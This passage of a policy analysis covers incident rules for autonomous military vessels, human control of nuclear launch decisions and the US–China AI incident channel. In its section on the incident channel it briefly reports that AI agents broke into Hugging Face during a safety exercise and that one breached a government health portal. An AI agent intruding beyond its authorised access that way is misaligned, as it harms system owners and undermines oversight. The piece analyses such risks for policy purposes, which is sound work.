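| Distance and no mock attacks | Predict how close it will pass, and keep weapons and targeting radar pointed elsewhere | The distance, the direction of a gun or launcher, and radar emissions |
| Marking | Show its degree of autonomy with paint, lights or a radio signal | The marking, but not whether it is true |
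| Keep-out areas | Know its position and stay outside, or enter only unarmed | Its position, and sometimes whether it carries weapons |
| Communication | Broadcast its identity, and answer calls or pass them to a person | Whether it answers, and whether its broadcast position matches radar |
| Loss-of-control signal | Detect that its operators can no longer control it, and announce this | The signal, but not the fault |
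| Firing second | Hold fire until somebody fires at it | Nothing, until somebody does |

### Right of way and distance

Under the collision regulations, two powered vessels meeting head-on both turn to starboard, and when two cross, the one that sees the other on its starboard side gives way. Software can follow these rules, but a vessel with nobody aboard can't follow every rule literally. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* notes that existing agreements call for precautions such as a round-the-clock lookout, and someone would have to decide whether cameras and microphones count as one.

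"Well clear" needs a calculation. Let **p** be the other vessel's position relative to the machine, and **v** its velocity relative to the machine. If both keep their course and speed, they will be closest after a time

t = −(**p** · **v**) / |**v**|²,

and the distance between them will then be |**p** + **v**t|. Suppose the other vessel is four nautical miles ahead and 0.3 miles to one side, and the two are closing at 30 knots. They will pass in eight minutes, 0.3 miles apart. If the agreed minimum is one mile, the machine has to turn now. An officer on the other ship can do the same calculation from radar and watch whether it does, which makes distance an unusually good subject for an agreement.

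A one-mile separation is far too large in a crowded strait and far too small for an aircraft, so the parties would need different distances for different places and vehicles. Negotiators in the 1970s couldn't agree on even one distance. Agreement might be easier now, because each navy has to choose distances for its own software anyway and would only have to tell the other side what they are.

### Marking the degree of autonomy

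Horowitz and Scharre suggest that uncrewed vehicles could show how autonomous they are, much as fighter pilots tip a wing to show an opponent the missiles underneath. But a stripe painted on a boat is easier to fake than a missile. A navy might mark a remotely controlled vessel as autonomous to scare rivals away, or mark an autonomous one as remotely controlled so that rivals would assume a person was watching.

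Even an accurate marking that a system is autonomous could mislead people. Many systems switch between modes, and in 2003 an American officer didn't realise that his own Patriot battery was in automatic mode. A foreign captain reading a coloured light would know much less. Horowitz and Scharre warn that a signal people trust but misunderstand could be worse than no signal. Shugart's 2024 CNAS report lists remote or autonomous operation among the things a rival can't readily verify, which makes it a poor basis for an agreement.

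A marking that means only "nobody aboard" seems more useful. Whether anyone was aboard was the most important question in 2019 and 2023, and a state has less reason to lie about it, since putting the marking on a crewed ship would expose its own sailors to attack by a rival who thought the ship was uncrewed.

### Keep-out areas

States could agree to keep autonomous systems out of certain places, such as demilitarised zones, airliner routes or waters that several countries claim. Such boundaries are easy to program and fairly easy to check. But incidents are most dangerous in places whose ownership is disputed, and a government that keeps its machines out of them may seem to be conceding its claim. Horowitz and Scharre therefore expect this measure to work best where both sides already accept that an area is disputed and have some arrangement for keeping their forces apart.

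Shugart tries to avoid the problem by having the two countries define types of area in advance without naming specific places. In a crisis, either country could then announce that its uncrewed systems would operate unarmed in a particular area, without committing to a permanent boundary. A rival could check the vehicles it found, but small or stealthy ones may still escape notice, and it would not know how many it had missed.

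### Communication and loss of control

Existing agreements rely on someone on the bridge being able to use a radio. Shugart wants uncrewed vehicles to have working frequencies on which crewed ships and aircraft can reach them. In the simplest version, the call is relayed to an operator ashore. If there is no link to the operator, the vehicle could still recognise and acknowledge a few standard messages, such as a request to turn away.

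The 2014 memorandum also lists things that commanders shouldn't do to people, such as shining a laser at them, but it has no equivalent list for machines. Shugart would add blinding a vehicle's navigation sensors and jamming its control link. A vehicle with blinded sensors is more likely to hit something, and its owners may mistake the interference for the start of an attack.

He would also like a way to announce that a vehicle has "gone rogue". A ship that can't manoeuvre as the rules require already shows two red lights, one above the other, and others keep away. A government could misuse such a signal by ordering an attack and then blaming a malfunction. To discourage this, the parties could agree that the signal doesn't excuse any damage and that other ships may disable a vehicle that shows it and keeps coming. The harder problem is that a vehicle can detect that it has lost its link,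 but not that its software has misclassified a fishing boat.

### Firing second

If rivals can't agree on a shared rule, Horowitz and Scharre suggest that a country could declare on its own that its autonomous ships will not fire first but will fire back. If every country did the same, no autonomous ship would start a fight. The rule would be worth following even without a treaty, much as it is worth keeping to the right when driving, because everyone wants to avoid a crash.

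The two gunboats in the earlier example followed this rule, and one faulty burst still started a growing battle. A promise to fire second therefore needs the same cap and pause that the gunboats needed. It also needs a narrow definition of being fired on, since a stray shell or a misread radar signal could otherwise trigger return fire. The promise is nearly impossible to verify, because a rival can learn how a machine responds to fire only by firing on it.

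### Checking behaviour without seeing the code

Horowitz and Scharre argue that an incidents agreement doesn't require access to an autonomous vehicle's code, because it regulates what the vehicle does in view of others. This matters because a rival can't see the program from outside, and governments are unlikely to hand over their targeting software.

A rival can gain some confidence in a vessel by observing it. If the vessel breaks the distance rule in one encounter out of 20, a rival who watches 60 encounters has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation. If the rival sees none, it can be fairly sure that the vessel's violation rate is lower than one in 20. But a software update can change the behaviour of the whole fleet overnight, and the rival then has to start counting again.

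A machine could also behave well only in ordinary conditions. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised an emissions test and cut pollution while it lasted. Researchers caught the company by measuring exhaust on the road, outside test conditions. The equivalent for navies would be to provoke an armed vessel in a crisis, which they can't do safely. Watching peacetime encounters can confirm that peacetime rules are working, but it reveals almost nothing about what CNAS calls "in-extremis rules of engagement".

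That may be enough for an incidents agreement. In 1972 both navies wanted fewer collisions in peacetime, because a collision might have started a war. Neither tried to find out what the other's captains would do if war came.

Autonomous vessels could make the annual review more productive. A Soviet admiral who accepted a complaint had to persuade hundreds of captains to behave differently, whereas a navy can correct a fault in its software once and send the update to every vessel, and the other side will see the result within weeks. But because every vessel runs the same program, one bad update could cause violations everywhere at once.

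### When a rival wants the risk

The 1972 agreement worked because both the United States and the Soviet Union wanted fewer incidents, which China may not want. A National Defense University study describes Chinese harassment of American surveillance ships and aircraft as a deliberate attempt to make those missions harder and riskier until the United States changes its behaviour. Shugart thinks China also treats military hotlines as a reward for good American conduct and withholds them when relations are bad, which is when they are most useful.

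The record of existing rules fits this view. In 1998 the two countries set up regular talks on maritime safety. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane, killing the Chinese pilot, and China held the American crew for 11 days. The two countries discussed the collision at a special meeting of the talks that September. Close passes by Chinese ships and aircraft have continued since the 2014 memorandum, and Shugart says some of them broke the collision regulations.

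Pedrozo, who advised on investigations under the 1998 arrangement, opposed any US–China version of the 1972 agreement. His strongest reason was that such an agreement covers navies, while most of the harassment between 2005 and 2009 came from Chinese civilian agencies and from fishing or cargo vessels. In March 2009, two cargo ships directed by Chinese government vessels tried to snag the sonar cable of the American surveillance ship Impeccable, then stopped in front of the ship. He also argued that the agreement would give the Chinese navy undeserved prestige, since it was no match for the Soviet navy, and that the existing collision regulations were sufficient.

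Those last two arguments are weaker now. Pedrozo counted no Chinese aircraft carriers in 2012, but China now has three, and more warships than any other country. The collision regulations may have sufficed for crewed ships, but they don't yet specify what a vessel without a master or a lookout should do. The point about civilian vessels is stronger now, because a machine is easier to disguise than a crew. A research drone and a military one can look identical, and Shugart notes that a rival can't readily tell whether a commercial operator is working for a state. He gives the American example of privately operated Saildrone vessels that sailed under contract for the US Navy in the Persian Gulf, so the United States would also have to give up some useful ambiguity under a new agreement.

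Baker (2025), in *Caught in the Undertow*, expects states to use uncrewed vessels for harassment short of war because the law at sea is so unclear that they can do it "at little legal cost". She worries that a state will wrongly assume its target will tolerate one more nuisance. Global ECCO's *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems* explains that the legal treatment of these craft depends on whether they count as ships or vessels at all, which is part of the uncertainty. The law of the sea defines a warship partly by its crew.

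Clear rules could make some harassment easier. If a fishing captain learns that an uncrewed patrol boat always turns away at one mile, he can drive it off its station by steering at it repeatedly. Shugart also warns that a rival may provoke a vehicle to record how it responds, which reveals its programming. Human captains are harder to exploit this way because they get suspicious.

The parties could reduce this problem by agreeing that repeated close approaches count as harassment, whoever makes them, and that after, say, the third approach an operator takes over and may hold course. The vehicle's recordings would then go to the next review. These steps will not stop a government that orders the harassment, but they do separate persistent offenders from careless ones, and an officer who knows which he is facing is less likely to overreact.

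The idea has some support in China. In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese army, called for measures of this kind between China and the United States, including on military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as a model. Shugart adds that Chinese doctrine stresses keeping control of a crisis, and an accidental war would be the worst failure of that control. But Chinese officials tend to want trust before verification, while Americans hope verification will create trust, so a proposal that began with inspections would probably fail.

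### Acting alone

Shugart recommends that the United States begin by declaring, without waiting for China, that it is applying the 2014 and 2015 understandings and CUES to its own uncrewed vessels and aircraft, preferably together with allies such as Japan, Australia and the Philippines. It would then ask China for small amendments to the existing texts, and only later for new rules on frequencies, jamming or nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed vehicles.

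He and Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution had tested the options in the tabletop exercise whose participants favoured acting even without China. It was set six years in the future, with an American carrier group supporting the Philippines against China in the South China Sea and large fleets of drones on both sides.

Shugart told Breaking Defense that the United States "likely isn't giving away much" because it would probably program its vehicles to behave that way anyway. A public declaration would also put some pressure on Beijing. And careful vehicles would have fewer accidents than reckless ones, even when operating around reckless ones. That last argument is the most persuasive because it doesn't depend on China changing its behaviour, but it applies to accidental collisions and misunderstandings much more than to deliberate ramming.

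The proposed declaration reserves a right to suspend the rules at any time, so the objection that it would limit US freedom of action is weak. But this right creates another problem. The exercise suggested that both sides might drop the rules in a crisis, when they would be most valuable, partly because losing machines is easy to accept. Suspending the rules publicly would at least warn the other side to keep its distance. Quietly ignoring them would be worse than never having made the declaration, because a Chinese captain might be relying on it.

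Moving first could also make Beijing suspect that the rules were drafted to suit American technology. The United States can partly address this suspicion by choosing rules China has already accepted for crewed ships and changing only the definitions.

### What has happened since

The need for rules is growing faster than governments are agreeing on them. *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, finds that more states are developing uncrewed maritime systems for military use, and Baker notes that the United States, China and Russia have all deployed them. No rival governments have announced an agreement on encounters between such systems.

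The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency that regulates shipping, is working on a code for autonomous ships. In early 2024 it planned to have a voluntary version in effect in 2025 and a binding one in 2028, according to Shugart's CNAS report. The organization later rescheduled adoption of the voluntary code for May 2026 and moved the binding version to 2032. The code is for cargo ships, so it would not bind navies. An update to the collision regulations would matter more, because those also apply to warships.

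American and Chinese officers met under the 1998 arrangement in Shanghai in April 2025 and in Hawaii that November. In September 2026 the two governments also announced a channel for AI incidents. They might use it to explain a collision between drones, but it sets no safe distance to prevent one. The 1998 talks are the natural place to set that distance. Shugart's minimal amendment would need only a sentence or two extending the 2014 and 2015 texts to uncrewed vessels and aircraft, and a promise by both navies to follow the existing rules as far as their machines can.

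## Human control of nuclear launch and the US–China incident channel

The United States and China have no agreed rules for encounters between their uncrewed vessels, but in November 2024 they agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This human fail-safe doesn't cover the warnings and advice that come before a decision. In September 2026 the two governments also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, a confidence-building measure, but neither has publicly defined an incident.

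### Who has promised what

In a 2022 paper for the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States, Britain and France promised to keep human control and involvement for "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI, although its wording would plainly apply to AI.

President Biden and President Xi Jinping of China made a narrower statement in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, describe this as an echo of the 2022 paper, but the statement omits the word "informing". The 2022 wording requires a person to stay involved in judging whether a warning is real, at least if that judgement is critical to the decision. A state could automate every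 step up to the decision and still comply with the Lima wording.

The original draft of an American-led declaration on the responsible military use of AI included the broader phrase, according to Shanahan, but the final version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the Pentagon used the broader wording and promised to keep a human in the loop. In December 2024 Congress wrote a looser version into the annual defense act, which states as US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear order requires positive human action. The policy statement includes no penalty or ban on spending. A 2023 bill would have barred funds for any autonomous system that could launch nuclear weapons without meaningful human control, but it did not pass.

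Russia has made no matching pledge. Its published nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, comes close in substance because it reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president, but it does not address AI.

In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command systems, by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It urges nuclear-armed states to keep human control and oversight of command systems that use AI. The United States and Russia voted against it. Nuclear-armed states usually resist attempts by other countries to set terms for their arsenals, and this resolution covers the whole command system, not just the final decision, so the two countries' votes don't mean that they want automated launch.

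Saltini and Pan note that there is no simple way to verify any of these pledges. A foreign observer can't inspect the command system, and even a launch would not reveal whether a person had ordered it. The pledges may still be useful inside each government, because an official asked to approve an automatic launch system can object that the president has publicly ruled it out. They require little sacrifice, though, since no government is known to want such a system for a first strike.

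### The pledge stops at the decision

American doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions, which Shanahan sets out. The last two columns of the table show how the two pledges apply if read literally.

| Function | What it involves | Lima statement, 2024 | Three-power paper, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assigning, deploying and maintaining weapons and crews | Not covered | Not covered |
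| Planning | Preparing plans for nuclear use | Not covered | Covered if critical to the decision |
| Situation monitoring | Collecting and assessing information on forces, targets and world events | Not covered | Covered if critical to the decision |
| Decision-making | Assessment, review and consultation on whether to use nuclear weapons | Covers the decision but not the advice | Covered |
| Force direction | Carrying out or stopping the decision | Unclear | Covered |

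The four false missile warnings between 1979 and 1995 all arose in situation monitoring, a function that a state could hand to software without breaking any promise made in Lima.

Little is public about how far any state has gone in this direction. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, told senators in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making". He added that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. Saltini and Pan report that he had earlier talked about automating data collection, speeding up processing and sharing data faster with allies. Other nuclear powers also tend to describe AI as a tool that helps people make faster and better-informed decisions.

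It is hard to say where the nuclear system begins. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command and communications, according to Shanahan, and many more ordinary networks feed into them. He gives the example of Project Maven, the Pentagon's use of computer vision for military intelligence. If a program like that detected signs that a rival's missile launchers had left their garages, the information could reach the president during a nuclear crisis, although nobody had bought the program for that purpose.

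### The military's case

Proponents of AI in warning and analysis argue that it would give leaders more time and fewer false alarms. Officers took six to eight minutes to dismiss the alarm of November 1979. If software could gather the same evidence in two minutes, a president facing a possible attack by land-based missiles would have four to six more minutes to think. Missiles from a submarine near the coast might arrive in three minutes, so faster software could allow some assessment where there would otherwise be none.

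Software could also catch mistakes caused by poor communication. In 1995, Norway's notice of its research rocket launch never reached the Russian radar crews. A program that held every launch notice could have matched the rocket to its notice within seconds and shown the crews its announced and actual paths. Shanahan accepts that AI could improve early warning, help verify arms control and make warheads safer.

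However, leaders may not keep the extra minutes, because a military that can assess a warning in two minutes may rewrite its procedures so that the president has to decide sooner. The same technology could also leave the rival less time to decide. Shanahan's greatest worry about stability is AI that can continuously track mobile missile launchers and submarines, because a state depends on those forces surviving a first strike. If Beijing thought that Washington could find all its launchers, it would have more reason to fire early, on less evidence, and would be more likely to act on a false alarm.

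Tools that only check warnings, such as a program that matches rockets to launch notices, don't create that problem.

### How a machine can shape the decision

Critics of relying on the pledge argue that software can largely determine a decision that a person formally makes. For example, a president might get a call at three in the morning, after a program has sorted through 10,000 reports and passed on the 20 it rated most important. Because the program gives extra weight to anything that resembles its model of an attack, 18 of the 20 point to an attack. Another program has drafted three responses, all military, and estimated the deaths each would cause. The president asks sensible questions for four minutes and picks the least violent of the three.

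A person controlled that decision as fully as the Lima statement requires. But the president never learned about the 9,980 other reports, and nobody had drafted an option to wait. A more sceptical president would not necessarily have done better, since almost everything the president was shown supported the same conclusion.

Presidents have always depended on information filtered by human staff, and the Kremlin's officers filtered reports to suit their leaders long before language models existed. But a president can ask an adviser why something is missing, and rival agencies tend to leave out different things. If the agencies all use the same model, they may leave out the same things. One advantage of software is that someone can rerun it with different settings and compare the results, but only if they have time and know that software did the filtering.

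Shanahan therefore wants US national security leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment behind a nuclear option. Like a label on the AI-written report about the Chinese ship, this requirement could fail because a chatbot's answer can pass into an ordinary intelligence summary, and from there into a nuclear briefing, without anyone mentioning its source. The rule would have to apply to intelligence work in general, since an analyst can't know in advance which report will matter in a nuclear crisis.

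An enemy could also supply the misleading evidence. Shanahan expects adversaries to use fabricated audio or video of leaders, and disinformation tailored to the indicators that analysts watch. Hacking a warning system might be harder than planting a few hundred false reports that a sorting program is likely to rate as important.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Perimeter system is the hardest historical case for the pledge, because it would have left the launch decision to a few duty officers in a bunker who knew little beyond their sensor readings. They would have fired command rockets to fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the missiles still in their silos.

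In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman reports that Soviet planners considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter, their nuclear retaliation system, and rejected it. The version that kept officers in the launch decision went on duty in 1985. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, told a newspaper that the system was still on duty. Nobody outside Russia knows how much of it is automatic today.

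Perimeter would satisfy the Lima wording, since nothing launches until the officers act. But they are in a much worse position than the president in the imaginary briefing, who can at least phone someone. If a single nuclear weapon exploded by accident near Moscow and cut communications, the officers might see the same readings as after an attack meant to destroy the leadership. They would be unable to reach the people who could explain the accident, and following their orders would probably mean launching everything.

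Perimeter was also meant to let leaders wait when a warning was doubtful. Whether this makes accidental war less likely overall depends on how often the system would misfire. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Perimeter reduces the yearly chance of a leader launching on a false warning from 0.05% to 0.01%, and that the command switches it on in a crisis once every ten years. It then reduces the total risk only if the chance of a mistaken launch is below 0.4% each time it is switched on (0.04% ÷ 0.1). Nobody has tested the system in a nuclear war, so nobody can know whether its chance of a mistaken launch is below that figure.

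Russian politicians also use Perimeter, known as "Dead Hand", as a threat. In July 2025 former president Dmitry Medvedev reminded Donald Trump of it during an argument on social media, and Trump announced the next day that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move. Shanahan warns that believing a rival has reduced human oversight could be destabilising, even if the belief is false. A Russian statement about how many people Perimeter requires would therefore be useful even if nobody could fully check it.

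### The proposal for an American dead hand

In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists on deterrence, proposed something similar for the United States in an article for War on the Rocks. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles are shortening the time between the detection of an attack and its arrival.
2. A president may soon have too little time to decide, or may be dead before giving an order.
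3. An enemy that expects this may be tempted to strike first.
4. A system that detects an attack and carries out responses chosen in advance would make retaliation certain again.
5. So the United States may need to build one, using AI.

The first premise is partly right. Cruise missiles that are hard to detect on radar do reduce warning time. Hypersonic gliders change less than their name suggests, because long-range ballistic missiles already fly at least as fast. Gliders fly lower, so ground radars detect them later, but satellites can still detect the heat of the rocket that launches them.

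Premise 3 is weaker, because American missile submarines would survive such a strike and the presidency would pass to a successor. If the United States fears losing its whole leadership, it can authorize senior officers to retaliate, as Eisenhower did for some circumstances in the 1950s. This delegation has its own dangers, but the officers could at least wait for evidence and consider what had happened.

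The proposal also removes the person who might disbelieve a false warning. In the earlier example, the yearly chance of an accidental war was 0.0005 if the president fired on one in twenty confirmed false alarms. A machine that fired on every one would raise that chance to 0.01. Its designers could require more confirmation before it fired, but that would take time, and the reason for building the machine was a lack of time.

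Shanahan, who was running the Pentagon's AI center in 2019, rejected Lowther and McGiffin's idea within weeks. He said he supported military AI as strongly as anyone, but not in nuclear command and control. Lowther and McGiffin did identify a real problem, and leaving the formal decision with a president who has three minutes to make it does not solve it. More survivable forces, which Odom wanted in 1980, would help more.

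### Fail-safe reviews

A fail-safe review examines a nuclear force for ways that an accident, a false warning, a hacker or someone acting without authority could set off a weapon or start a war. The reviewers trace each path and recommend ways to block it. They have to examine the warning sensors and communications as well as the weapons, because a president could mistakenly order the launch of a missile that has no safety flaws.

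The United States carried out such a review at the end of the Cold War, when a panel led by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the UN, examined the whole system. Sam Nunn, who had pressed for that review as a senator, later campaigned for another to cover cyberattacks and other new dangers. Congress required one in the defense act for 2022, covering the weapons, the command system and the warning network. The findings are not public, so outsiders can't tell what the reviewers concluded about AI or whether the Pentagon acted on their conclusions.

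Secrecy is reasonable here because a list of ways a nuclear war could start by accident would help anyone trying to cause one. A government could still disclose that it had done a review, what the review covered, and how many recommendations it had adopted. Each nuclear state could do this on its own, without revealing secrets to a rival.

Saltini and Pan propose a stricter version, borrowed from civil nuclear power. They think a rule such as "keep a human in the loop" resembles early reactor safety rules, which prescribed particular equipment without estimating how likely an accident was. American regulators later added targets for outcomes, such as a 1986 guideline that a reactor should have less than a one-in-a-million chance per year of a large radioactive release. Regulators explain this focus on outcomes with the example of a parachute that has to open above 5,000 feet, whether by a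 cord or automatically. For nuclear command, Saltini and Pan suggest keeping the risk of an accidental launch below one in ten million a year.

To estimate the risk, engineers draw an event tree, which starts with a fault and multiplies the chances that each safeguard fails to stop it. Suppose that an AI system invents evidence of an attack once every ten years. Automatic checks miss 1% of these errors, the operators miss 5% of what remains, and a president would act on 1% of what reached the White House. The chance of an accidental launch in an average year is then

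0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0000005,

or one in two million, which is five times the proposed limit. (These rates are invented.)

Crises raise the risk. Suppose the two countries are in a serious crisis 1% of the time, and that during a crisis the operators miss half the errors and a president would act on 10% of them. Crises would then add another one in two million, roughly doubling the total to one in a million, and an estimate based only on ordinary days would leave out about half the risk.

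This approach relies heavily on numbers that nobody knows. Confirming an accident rate of one in ten million a year from experience would take about 30 million years without an accident. Saltini and Pan concede that these methods struggle with human and organisational failures, which are most of what matters here. They argue that it would still be useful for governments to find that they can't show the risk to be acceptably low, because this would reveal how little a promise of human control guarantees.

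The method is probably most useful for comparing designs. In the example, an independent radar feed that halved the errors operators missed would halve the risk, whatever the true starting risk was. A limit agreed between rivals is much less practical, since each could choose convenient assumptions and neither could inspect the other's calculation.

### The channel agreed in September 2026

The pledge on nuclear weapons covers only the decision to use them, and it gives neither side a way to ask the other what its machines are doing. On 25 September 2026, at the end of Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, but they published separate texts. The table compares the White House version, as reposted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), with the Chinese version in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach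 eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

| | White House text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Regular talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Terminology | The leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" | Not among the eight outcomes |

The difference in terms is mostly political. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", but did not adopt it. The difference could still cause trouble later, because "super intelligence" might suggest only the most advanced models, while "AI" would include the simple program on a patrol boat. If the parties never define an incident, each could honestly think that a particular event falls outside the agreement.

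Officials and specialists have so far discussed the channel as a way to deal with accidents and misuse involving advanced AI models, rather than encounters between weapons. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, told the US state broadcaster VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. AI agents have already broken into computer systems. In July 2026, hundreds of agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

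A similar intrusion between rivals could look much like an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that the intrusion was not an attack. The owner of the patrol vessel in the opening example faced the same problem, although here nobody has fired a shot.

The texts make no provision for using the channel after a drone collision or a mistaken shot, though they don't forbid it. The Chinese text mentions a separate memorandum on crisis communication between the two militaries, which the two sides promised to conclude "as soon as possible". A channel set up under it would suit a clash at sea better, because the people answering would presumably be officers with access to ships' records.

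### What the Shenzhen meetings produced

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Pacific economies. Shortly beforehand, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cited Reuters' sources as saying that the emergency mechanism was not yet working and that contact still depended largely on senior officials reaching each other directly. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to work out at the talks how to warn each other about safety problems, and to share methods of testing advanced models.

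Xi told Trump that the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). They also agreed to draw up an action plan for stable relations (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not explain what they would be or when the two sides would negotiate them (WGCU, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results*, 2026). Neither government announced that the incident channel had opened.

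Both presidents also met Vladimir Putin on the 19th. Their joint statement, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), repeats that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promises talks on reducing nuclear risks, but does not mention AI. The statement was an obvious opportunity for Russia to join the Lima pledge, which would have taken only one sentence. The promised talks could be another.

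In a television interview on 20 November, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This would extend the principle of the Lima statement well beyond nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement. Bessent is also responsible for the economy, not the armed forces.

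He also described it in two ways, referring once to "any military decisions" and once saying that "no major military operation should be launched" without a person involved. The first version would rule out running most air-defence systems in automatic mode. The second would permit nearly everything that has gone wrong in the cases so far, because a Patriot battery that fires at a jet or a patrol boat that returns fire is not launching a major operation. The planned boarding of the Chinese ship might have counted as one, but people were involved at every stage.

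TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations are major and how much human involvement is enough. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He also said that specialists have not worked out enough concrete scenarios for how an AI error could start or widen a war. A short written list of decisions that humans must make, such as whether to fire on a crewed ship or on anything connected with nuclear forces, would be more useful than the general principle.

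### What made the Moscow hotline useful

The hotline between Washington and Moscow carried text, not speech, so that translators had time to work and nobody could misread a tone of voice. Operators at both ends sent test messages every hour, so they would have noticed a fault on the line within an hour.

Leaders first used the Washington–Moscow hotline in a crisis in June 1967, during the Six-Day War. When Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship Liberty, President Johnson sent carrier aircraft towards it and told Moscow over the hotline that they were going only to investigate. This gave Soviet commanders who saw the aircraft on radar an explanation before they could assume a more threatening one.

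In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear explosion, and to do the same if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference. The US–China AI channel still lacks a comparable definition of what must be reported. Melanie Sisson of Brookings, speaking to VOA, offers a starting point by distinguishing accidents in AI research from deliberate attacks. She thinks anything affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

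### Calls that Beijing did not answer

The United States and China have a much worse record of communicating in a crisis. They agreed on a hotline between their presidents in 1998 and one between their defence ministries in 2008. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, the American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials who would not take his calls. Kurt Campbell, a senior American official on Asia, said in 2021 that the hotline had rung for hours in an empty room. In February 2023, soon after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China declined.

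One explanation, from Shugart, is that China withholds contact when relations are bad. Some Chinese strategists also argue that a reliable hotline would encourage American forces to take more risks near China. A third explanation is that in the first hours of a crisis, a Chinese officer may have no authority to say anything until the party leadership has settled on a position, so answering the phone would only be embarrassing. A better telephone wouldn't fix any of these problems, but an agreement that the first call requires no reply might help with the third.

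Calls arranged in advance have gone better. In October 2020, after intelligence suggested that Beijing feared an American attack, the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs, Mark Milley, called his Chinese counterpart and told him none was coming. Milley had time to arrange the call, and the two men already knew each other.

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing forum modelled on the two militaries' maritime talks, which began in 1998. They find that such talks last when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides get something practical from them. But China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024.

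The first official talks on AI ended even sooner. American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva in May 2024, but the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that the arrangement did not continue after the American administration changed. Permanent technical staff, which Triolo also recommends, would make the new channel depend less on who is president and how well the two leaders get along.

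### Calling first

An incident channel does the most good when the country at fault calls before the other country notices the problem. Suppose China finds an American AI program in its power grid and initially considers an attack and an accident equally likely. Suppose also that a government whose program has escaped reports it before the victim notices 60% of the time, while an attacker does so only 5% of the time, as a cover story. An early call then lowers China's estimate of the chance of an attack from 50% to about 8%. An apology after China has complained barely changes the estimate, because an attacker would apologise too.

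Under the same numbers, the channel also has a drawback. If China finds the program and has received no call, its estimate rises to about 70%. Once a channel exists, silence looks suspicious, even if the other government failed to call only because it didn't know about the program.

When an incident starts at an AI company, its government is quite likely to learn of it too late to give a prompt warning. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July, but the company did not establish until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, so Washington could not have warned anybody during that week. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to their own governments. Those rules would have to require reports of suspected incidents within hours, before anyone was sure of the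 cause, and the two governments would have to accept some false alarms from each other.

Military incidents are easier to report quickly, because a navy usually knows within minutes that one of its vessels has fired. It may not know why, but it could report the shot, say that no one had ordered it, and promise to share the recordings. If the memorandum between the two militaries required such a message within the first hour, B's leaders in the opening example would have that account to consider before deciding how to respond.

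## Rules on human control of weapons: the UN talks and the US directive

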